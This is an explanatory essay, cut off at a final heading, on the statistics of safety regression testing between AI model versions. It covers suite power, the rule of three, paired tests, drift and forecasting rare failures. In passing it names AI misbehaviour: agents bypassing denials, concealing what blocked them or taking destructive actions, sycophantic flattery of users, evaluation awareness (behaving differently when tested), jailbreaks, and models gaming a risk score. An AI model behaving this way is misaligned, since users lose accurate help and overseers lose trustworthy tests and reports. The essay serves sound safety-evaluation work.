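# What safety regression testing between AI model versions cannot catch

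## What a safety regression test is and what a pass claims

A safety regression test checks whether a new version of an AI model does anything unwanted that the previous version did less often or not at all. The developer runs both versions on a fixed set of prompts or tasks, scores the responses by the same rules and compares the scores. The new version passes if it scores no worse, and a pass counts towards the decision to release it. The practice comes from software engineering, where programmers re-run old tests after each change to a program. OpenAI reports such results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

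A "version" here can be a new model with a new name, an old model after a little further training, or the same model with a new tool or a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). Any of these changes can affect how the model responds, so each is a reason to run the tests again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also includes major updates to the documents that a system searches before it answers.

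### From a failure to a release decision

A safety regression test starts when a tester finds a failure, such as the model giving instructions for making a poison when the request is framed as a scene from a play. The developer records the conversation as a test case, adds variants, and sets a rule for what counts as failing. The accumulated cases form the regression suite.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed one such suite, for a marketing assistant, through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. The suite grew from 59 to 133 cases, drawn from real internal sessions, odd cases found before release and hostile queries written by the developers. The assistant's success rate fell as the scenarios got harder, so a lower score late in the study does not show that the assistant got worse. Scores for two versions are comparable only if both answer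 the same cases under the same grading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in older cards.

The developer runs the suite on both the candidate version and the version now in use. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. The failure rate is the share of responses that fail on that particular set of inputs. For example, OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" around conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that the error rates on these benchmarks do not represent production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring.

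The release gate then determines which results block a release. Maiorano used a gate with three outcomes. A build went forward if it passed at least 95% of the safety tests and met four other targets. A safety score below 66.5% led to immediate rejection, and anything in between required an engineer's review. The gate could therefore let through a build that failed one safety test in twenty. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) sketch a stricter rule for a coding assistant, with no security violations allowed. They concede that they set the thresholds by intuition in their own trial, which used 25 prompts on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, and they list the choice of thresholds as an open problem.

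Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give the comparison a statistical form. Both versions respond to the same prompts. A scoring function rates each response between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity, so each version has its own distribution of scores: P for the old version and P′ for the new. The hypothesis under test is

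D(P, P′) ≤ ε

where D measures the distance between the two distributions and ε is the amount of change that the tester will tolerate. The test raises an alarm once the scores count heavily enough against this hypothesis, and its design holds the chance of a false alarm to a level that the tester picks, 5% in their experiments. The absence of an alarm carries no matching guarantee. Richter and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the test will eventually detect any change beyond the tolerance if the prompts never run out. A real suite does run out, and at that point "no alarm" can mean that nothing changed or that the tester stopped too soon.

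### What carries over from software testing

The software-testing firm imbus reproduces two standard definitions in its glossary entry *Regression testing*. One describes tests for defects that a change has introduced or uncovered in *unchanged* areas of the software. The other comes with a note that whether a set of regression tests is sufficient depends on the item under test and the modifications to it. Confirmation testing checks that a repaired defect no longer causes its failure, according to imbus' *The software testing technical terms*. A safety suite that grows out of past failures does both regression and confirmation testing.

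Like conventional software developers, AI developers turn each failure into a permanent test and run the whole collection after each change. These habits are sound, but three assumptions behind them do not hold for AI models.

An ordinary program normally produces the same output each time it gets the same input, but a language model chooses each next piece of text at random, according to a set of probabilities, so its responses to the same prompt can vary. A model that fails on a given prompt one time in fifty will pass a single run 98% of the time. Chishti and colleagues found that output from identical prompts could pass every check in one run and fail in another. In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a sign that the provider had changed something without announcing it, which may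 be right, but chance would also explain it.

Apart from random variation, individual answers change between versions even when the model improves overall. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family sort online comments into toxic and non-toxic. Across the updates from one model to another, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still made at least one previously right answer wrong 87.9% of the time. Those models are long obsolete, but *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) had already reported the same pattern in text classifiers after even the slightest changes in training.

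A programmer can treat a single failed regression test as a bug. Ma and colleagues argue that testers of language models should instead set thresholds for "slices", or groups of related cases, because the results of single cases change too often and a total for the whole suite hides too much. *CASPER* (2026) makes the same argument and proposes a way to find the slices automatically. Slices work well enough for toxicity labels but less well for grave failures, because a developer who sees one working recipe for a nerve agent will not want to average it with other results.

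Software tests also tend to have a known right answer, whereas somebody has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is safe. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* says the aim is to detect breached constraints, such as a weakened refusal, and "not to enforce identical text". The test can find problems only in what the grader examines. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate to a human, or authorise an action). This shows at once where a policy has shifted, but it stays at zero if the new version chooses the same outcomes as before and puts something dangerous in its answers, so *RADE* also scores the content.

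Graders also make mistakes. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured a drop in how well a monitor could spot misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. After reading the samples, its staff concluded that much of the drop probably came from a mismatch between the monitor and the grader, and OpenAI decided to leave two of the tests out of future cards until it had repaired them. The measured drop prompted staff to investigate, but a grader that overlooks failures produces a clean result, which gives nobody a reason to check.

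The most important assumption in regression testing is that a change affects only identifiable parts of a system. A programmer who alters the billing code can often trace which other parts depend on it and choose tests to match. Training a model adjusts numbers that affect all its behaviour, so no area can be assumed unchanged. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applies it to data, settings and "every other possible tweak".

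In the toxicity study, the update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy on general web comments by about 12 percentage points but lowered it by about 17 on discussions from the programming site GitHub, even though the task was the same. A tester who had only the web comments would have approved the update.

### What fixed suites do well

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the practice from a developer. When OpenAI identifies a failure mode, it often builds what it calls a static eval, a fixed set of tasks or environments with defined criteria for the model's responses. It tracks the results across model generations and deployments to follow progress and "identify regressions on known issues". The evals for GPT-6.2 cover agents that bypass explicit denials or attack infrastructure outside their task, models that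 conceal what stopped them finishing a job, destructive actions and leaks of sensitive data, agents that carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour. Named tests recur, and one of them, Blocker Deception, appears in both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) six weeks later.

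A fixed suite tests only for known issues, but within that limit it does things that are difficult with other methods. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in who is using the product cannot cause a difference in scores. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a problem for its observations of live use. The scores also carry over to production to some extent. In one OpenAI study, models that did better on an eval tended to do better in production too, even though their behaviour differed between the two settings.

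Fixed suites are also good at confirming repairs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. Comparing versions does catch declines in safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

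A test suite that consists of the old version's failures is biased in favour of the new version. A new version with just as many weaknesses in other places will look like an improvement. The fixed jailbreak set in the Astra card has this bias. It consists of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, and those models score lower on it, as OpenAI says one should expect. OpenAI had half the prompts written by an attacker that it kept out of training, which guards against a model that has merely learned the test but does not remove the bias against the older models.

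### From a pass to "no less safe"

Suppose a chat assistant handles 10 million conversations a day. Before releasing a new version, its developer runs it once on each prompt in a suite of 2,000. The grader finds no failures, so the version is cleared for release.

Whoever signs the release will want to conclude that the new version is no less safe in use than the old one. The test shows only that the new version gave one response to each of 2,000 prompts, and that the grader marked none of the responses as a failure. A single day's traffic is 5,000 times as large, and nobody selected its contents. Even if the grader is reliable, the conclusion follows from the test result only if four further conditions hold.

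1. The suite holds enough cases. If the failure rate had risen by an amount that matters, 2,000 single responses would probably have shown it. The probability that a test detects a real change of a given size is its power.
2. The suite holds the right cases, so that whatever got worse is among the things it tests. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, when it shipped an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and withdrew it within days.
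3. The testers drew out what the model can do. Prompting, tools, further training and effort all affect this, and the name for the whole business is elicitation. OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound, because other prompts or longer runs could bring out more.
4. The model behaves in the test as it does in use. A model that recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may act on what it thinks the tester wants.

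The conclusion needs all four, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Testing a hundred times as many prompts about poisons would give a far more precise failure rate for those prompts, but the developer would know no more about flattery. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set of shifted inputs as well as the permanent set, which helps with coverage but not with a model that recognises both sets as tests. OpenAI treats static evals as one source of evidence among several, alongside replaying real conversations through a new model and using AI agents to search for failures.

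Interpreting a failed test requires fewer assumptions than interpreting a pass. If the grader is right, one dangerous answer shows that the new version can give it, even if the suite is small and omits many topics. A pass is harder to interpret because the test may have missed problems, and of the four conditions, only the number of cases can be calculated before anyone runs a test.

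## How small a worsening the suite could have detected

Before running the test, a developer can calculate what a clean score on 2,000 prompts would rule out, using the number of prompts, a guess at the old version's failure rate and the smallest rise in that rate that would stop the release. The calculation should come first because anyone who chooses the smallest rise after seeing the scores will tend to choose one that the scores allow. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also warns against calculating power from the difference that a test happened to find. Power calculated this way rises with the size of that difference, so it adds no information to the result.

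### What 2,000 clean responses rule out

Suppose the new version fails on a share p of prompts like those in the suite. It gets through one prompt with probability 1 − p, and through n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which only 5% of runs would come out clean:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

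Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983.

For 2,000 prompts, the limit is 0.15%. With the example's 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 15,000 daily failures. The true rate may be far lower, but a clean run cannot establish that. A version that fails once in 1,000 responses, or 10,000 times a day, has a 14% chance of passing the suite without a failure.

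Extrapolating from 0.15% to 15,000 a day is valid only if the suite's prompts resemble real traffic. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. The test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another on a measure of textual similarity, and less than 0.06 against the real queries. Some of that gap is intended, since most users are not attackers, and the test sets may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. If the suite is harder than ordinary use, the failure rate in traffic is probably lower than in the suite, except for kinds of failure that the suite leaves out.

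Kaur's method also shows how far a clean run should shift an opinion. Someone might initially think the version equally likely to fail on one response in 1,000 or one in 2,000. A clean run of 2,000 responses is only (0.999/0.9995)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, times as likely at the higher rate, so the probability of that rate falls from 50% to 27%. If the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in 20,000, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 48%. If it is between 1% and 0.5%, the clean run all but rules out 1%. A clean run is therefore strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones, whose rate a developer can only forecast from other data.

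### Comparing two versions takes more prompts

Showing that a new version is no less safe than the old one requires comparing their failure rates, so a limit on only one of those rates is not enough. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 responses and the new one fails five times in 10,000. If each is tested on 2,000 prompts, there is a 30% chance that neither will fail. Their scores would then be identical, even though at 10 million responses a day the new version would fail 5,000 times a day, compared with 1,000 for the old one.

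To find out how many prompts a comparison needs, let the true failure rates be p₁ for the old version and p₂ for the new, with n prompts for each. The observed difference varies by chance, and the typical size of that variation is its standard error:

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the observed difference is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

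n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The table applies the formula to a doubling of the failure rate.

| Old rate | New rate | Prompts needed per version | Expected failures in 2,000 prompts (old, new) | Extra failures a day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | 20, 40 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 | 2, 4 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 | 0.2, 0.4 | 1,000 |

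Each time the failure rate drops tenfold, the test needs ten times as many prompts, because it always needs about the same number of failures, roughly 23 from the old version and 47 from the new. The suite of 2,000 prompts has 74% power to detect a doubling from 1%. If the rate doubles from 0.1%, the developer can expect two failures from the old version and four from the new, a gap that chance often produces when nothing has changed. With counts this small, an exact calculation is better than the formula. By that calculation, six failures against none is a significant difference, but five against none is not. A one-sided test, which checks only for a worsening, needs about a fifth fewer prompts.

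Kaur ran this kind of calculation for eight public evaluation suites, using 8,000 simulated runs per setting to estimate their power to detect a failure rate halving from 1% to 0.5%. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes the same number of prompts. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench. To reach 80%, a developer would need about 4,670 prompts per version in a two-sided test or 3,679 in a one-sided test. The simulated figures agree with the formula only for a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, even SafetyBench would have a power of about 47%.

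These results reflect only sample size, because Kaur assumed the failure rates and used only the number of prompts in each suite. The 250 XSTest prompts are safe requests that test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the figures do not rank the suites by quality. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power. The suites also do better at bounding a single failure rate. Seven of the eight are large enough that a version with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures.

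The usual gate passes a version unless the test shows a worsening, so a suite with 20% power to detect a given worsening will let through most versions that have worsened by that amount. Jarmak recommends giving no verdict when a comparison is too small for its purpose. A stricter gate requires evidence that the version has not become unacceptably worse. The developer calculates a confidence interval for the rise in the failure rate and releases the version only if the upper end is below the largest rise it will tolerate. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test, and under it a suite that is too small blocks the release.

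### Getting more out of the same responses

The formula treats the two versions as if each had answered its own random set of prompts. In a regression test both answer the same prompts, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a form of McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. The test counts the prompts that only the new version fails (b) and the prompts that only the old version fails (c). If the overall failure rate has not changed, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. A large excess of b over c is evidence of a worsening.

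Kübler and colleagues tried this on compressed copies of open models, which need fewer computing resources but may answer less well. Storing part of one model's working memory at lower precision cut its accuracy by 0.79 percentage points across about 25,000 questions. An unpaired comparison would have left it unclear whether that drop was real. In the paired test, chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 50,000 times. Rerunning the unchanged model altered 1.3% of the individual scores, and the test correctly did not flag a drop in accuracy.

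They also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points, in a larger model on about 20,000 questions. This result is weaker than it looks, because they used three variants of the test and raised an alarm if any one reached the 5% level. That guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%. If they had divided the 5% among the three variants, the 0.3-point drop would not have been significant.

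Pairing also helps less when failures are rare. The models in these experiments got around half the questions wrong, and largely the same half before and after compression. At low failure rates, the gain depends on whether both versions fail on the same prompts. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts without pairing, and about 780 with it if the new version fails on every prompt that the old one did. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed by almost nothing.

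To save computing, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose scores never change. They had a model answer 12,032 questions ten times each, and 5,604 always got the same score. Dropping those would have missed 11% of the score changes in one later comparison and 14% in another. That may be acceptable for a test of general ability, but in a safety suite a new failure would appear on a prompt that the old version never fails, and this method would drop such prompts.

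#### More responses or more prompts

A developer who can afford more responses can write new prompts or run the old ones again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a version of the sample-size formula that covers both. For the same 5% level and 80% power it reads

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / δ²

where δ is the smallest difference that the test should detect. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from prompt to prompt, and only more prompts reduce its effect. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each version's score varies when it answers the same prompt again, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of responses per prompt. In Miller's worked example, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, spending those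 responses on ten times as many questions would lower it to 4.2 points. New prompts are the better buy if the developer can get good ones.

Good prompts are often hard to get, but repeating the same ones can still help a suite detect much smaller differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both sources of chance error across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Variation among a model's answers to the same question usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test with one answer per problem can tell them apart. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

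Repeating a prompt also shows whether that particular prompt can still make the model fail, which an average over many prompts does not. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested GPT-4o and three smaller models, all well behind the current frontier, on about 225 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. With three responses per prompt, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. Broadwater then collected between 20 and 100 responses per prompt, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. Many prompts that had looked safe now produced occasional failures, and for some of them a model alternated between refusing and complying. Models with similar scores in the three-response test differed by up to a factor of two in the larger one. For most prompts, the estimates settled after 20 to 50 responses.

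Three clean responses are weak evidence about any one prompt, since the exact form of the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 63%. Shallow testing therefore undercounts the prompts that can cause a failure. But the average share of failing responses has the same expected value with three responses per prompt as with a hundred, if the settings are the same. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates how often models fail therefore doesn't apply to the average rate, which can be estimated soundly from single responses to many prompts. Repeats matter most when one bad answer is enough to do harm, because an attacker can ask again. At a 5% failure rate, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

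#### Prompts that resemble one another

All these calculations assume that prompts are independent, but prompts in a suite that grows out of past failures are not. A developer who records one successful request for a poison recipe and adds 24 rewordings has 25 prompts, but a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 unrelated questions.

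Kaur's rule of thumb for estimating the equivalent number of independent prompts is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the suite of 2,000 consists of 80 requests in 25 wordings each, with a correlation of only 0.1. It is then equivalent to about 590 independent prompts, and the upper limit after a clean run rises from 0.15% to about 0.5%, or some 51,000 failures a day. Kaur describes using the equivalent number in this way as a first approximation, but any positive correlation raises the limit.

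Repeated responses to one prompt form a group as well, so a developer has to report whether it counted prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produced harmful output but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

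### Many categories at once

Developers usually report safety results by category, which splits the sample. If the 2,000 prompts cover 20 categories equally, each category has 100, and one with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of up to 3%.

Testing each category separately also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which sets the level for each category at 0.25%. This holds the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% but reduces power. To detect a doubling from 1% in any given category, the developer now needs about 4,400 prompts per version instead of 2,300, or 88,000 per version for all 20 categories.

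Leaving the false alarms uncorrected also leads people to stop believing alarms. A team that sees an alarm at most releases will be tempted to rerun the failed test and accept a pass. If the test has 80% power, a version that has got worse will pass at least one of two runs 36% of the time. Jarmak advises recording the promotion rule before the comparison, since a team could otherwise excuse a worsening in a release it favours and block the same worsening in another. That rule should also cover what happens after an alarm, such as a second test on fresh prompts from the same category.

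Kübler and colleagues compare several ways of combining categories into one verdict. Pooling all the prompts works best when the new version is slightly worse everywhere. Testing the category with the sharpest drop, using a threshold corrected for picking the worst of many, works best when the damage is confined to one category. Developers seldom know in advance which pattern to expect, and running both tests means splitting the 5% significance level between them. If a few categories matter far more than the rest, developers can give those categories most of the prompts and choose their tests beforehand.

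### Slow drift

Even a well-designed comparison with the previous version can miss a decline that happens in small steps. Suppose the failure rate starts at 1% and each new version fails 10% more often than the one before. To detect the first step, from 1% to 1.1%, with 80% power, the developer would need about 163,000 prompts per version. With 2,000 prompts, the test would report a worsening about 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% when nothing has changed. The later steps are only slightly easier to detect, so eight successive versions would probably all pass. By then the failure rate would be 1.1⁸ times its starting value, or about 2.1%, and the example's users would encounter about 114,000 more failures a day than at the start.

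Testers can detect a gradual worsening by comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor. The 2,000 prompts that had little power to detect the change at each step have 83% power to detect the difference between the starting version and the eighth version after it. The gate also needs a limit on the total rise since the early version, because rises that each pass the per-step limit can still add up to a large one.

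The developer has to keep the reference version working because old scores go out of date. Jarmak recommends re-running at least a sample of the tests on the stored version. If the results of this unchanged model differ from its old scores, something in the test has changed, and Jarmak would block the release until the team finds the cause.

Using the version with the best past score as the reference favours one that was lucky in its test, and later versions will then seem to have got worse. Chance error in the reference version's score affects every comparison, so testers should sample more responses per prompt from it than from the candidates. Replacing the reference with a newer version after a few releases allows the drift to start again from a higher failure rate.

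A company that can reach a model only through the provider's service loses its reference version when the provider withdraws it. The company can still grade its stored responses again alongside the new version's responses, but only for prompts it ran before the withdrawal.

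## Failures too rare for the suite to show

With 10 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses happens 100 times a day. A suite of 2,000 prompts has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.99999²⁰⁰⁰) of showing it at least once. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it. Detecting that a new version has doubled the rate takes about 2.35 million responses from each version. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent after release.

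A model with a failure rate of one in 100,000 might fail on any prompt once in 100,000 tries, or it might fail every time on one prompt in 100,000. Rerunning the old prompts would eventually expose the first kind of failure, but only new prompts would expose the second.

Real models mix the two. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

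At this scale, a grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of requests appear to have failed at least once. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B shows that this study's grader did better than that on Olmo's answers, but anyone who estimates very low failure rates has to check that the grader's error rate is lower than the rates they are estimating.

### Scoring the prompts that pass

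*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast rare failures from test sets in which no prompt has failed. The method uses each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 and a prompt with one in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, but the first is a million times more likely to fail.

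Jones and colleagues measured this probability in three ways. The first, which takes the least computation, is to write a fixed sentence that reveals the forbidden information and calculate how likely the model is to produce exactly that sentence. This takes one pass through the model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The second is to calculate the probability of the key word alone, given the words before it. The third is to sample 100 or 500 responses to each prompt and count how many contain the key word. This count is a closer measure of the real harm, but it takes far more computation and cannot measure a probability much below one in 500.

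The fixed sentence can give misleading results in regression testing because a new version that opens its replies differently may become less likely to produce that sentence without becoming any less likely to give the information.

### Fitting and extending the tail

To forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the bulk of the data looks like. They assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, applies after they convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

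ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a higher probability of failure. In a Gumbel tail, each fixed increase in the score makes prompts rarer by the same factor. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to larger n. The theory does not guarantee that the Gumbel family is the right one. They argue for this choice partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, and partly from how well the line fits.

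Suppose a developer measures elicitation probabilities for the suite of 2,000 prompts. On the line fitted through the top ten scores, the tenth-highest prompt fails once in 10,000 responses and the highest fails once in 1,000. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so the line has slope a ≈ −8.0 and intercept b ≈ −23.1. For 2 million prompts, ln n is 14.5, so the predicted highest score, Q, is about −1.07. This converts to a failure probability of p = e^(−e^1.07), or about 5.4% per response.

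| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability that one prompt in that number exceeds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.01% | fitted to the suite |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | fitted to the suite |
| 20,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 200,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 2 million | 5.4% | forecast |

The developer would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure if it ran each of the ten highest-scoring prompts once. But a deployment of 2 million prompts is forecast to include one that fails about once in 18 tries.

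The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the line had put the highest prompt in the suite at one in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000, the figure for 2 million prompts would be 1.4% instead of 5.4%. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such methods generally use only a small part of the sample, so a suite of 2,000 prompts gives at most ten points for this line.

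### How accurate the forecasts have been

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers treated 100 to 1,000 of these as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment, then compared the forecast elicitation probability of the worst deployment prompt with the actual one. The models tested were versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which are now long out of date.

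Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual value. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In many of those misses, the forecast and actual probabilities were probably both negligible, since the average difference between forecast and actual values was below two percentage points.

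They compared the tail method with fitting a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. The bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. The gap widened when they forecast how often prompts would exceed a given elicitation probability. The tail method was then off by about a factor of six and the bell curve by more than three orders of magnitude, which suggests that typical prompts are a poor guide to the worst ones.

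A smaller experiment used sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku in place of fixed sentences. When no test prompt had reached an elicitation probability of 50% but some deployment prompt did, the forecast exceeded 50% three times out of four. Its deployments had at most 10,000 prompts. Even the main experiments extrapolated by no more than about three orders of magnitude, but going from 2,000 prompts to a day's traffic in the example would require 3.7 orders of magnitude.

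Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on conversations marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

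They trace these forecast errors to three causes. The top scores in a small sample are partly luck, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line is fitted in the usual way. The true tail may curve, which can make forecasts too high or too low. The deployment may also contain a rare and risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks, which makes the forecast too low.

The third cause may explain why the two studies disagree. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for each substance from one set of instructions, so the test set and the deployment contained much the same kinds of prompt, whereas real users write more varied ones.

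As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast fits it better. In a game where a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to guard a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, because the model may lower it without becoming safer.

### Making rare failures common and reweighting them

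Developers can also test risky inputs far more often than they occur in traffic, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose role-play requests make up one in 1,000 conversations, and the model fails on 1% of them and never on anything else. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, so a random sample would need a million prompts to include ten failures. If the developer makes role-play requests half of a 2,000-prompt suite, those 1,000 prompts should produce ten failures.

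The tester then has to give each failure less weight, because role-play is 500 times as common in the suite as in traffic. The weight is the share in traffic divided by the share in the suite, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.002/2,000, or one in 100,000. Statisticians call this stratified sampling when the tester divides the inputs into groups and fixes how many to draw from each. Importance sampling is more general because the tester can change the probability of each individual input, then weight each result by the ratio of its input's original probability to its new one.

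The estimate is right on average, but the suite still has only 1,000 prompts from the rest of the traffic. If none of them fails, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which is 300 times the developer's estimate. Reweighting reduces uncertainty mainly where the tester already suspects a problem.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, automated the search for risky inputs. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a random input would make a particular word-piece the model's top choice. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Their importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing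 each part of the input would affect the output, to favour inputs that produced the target word-piece.

They also tried methods that avoid the search. The best of these splits the model's internal activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so n real samples yield n² artificial ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

That ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that for the rarest outputs the input search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of exactly zero. That zero would look like a clean result. The recombination method tends to overestimate instead. Parulekar and Liu prefer overestimates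 where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, as it is at most release gates.

#### Searching among responses

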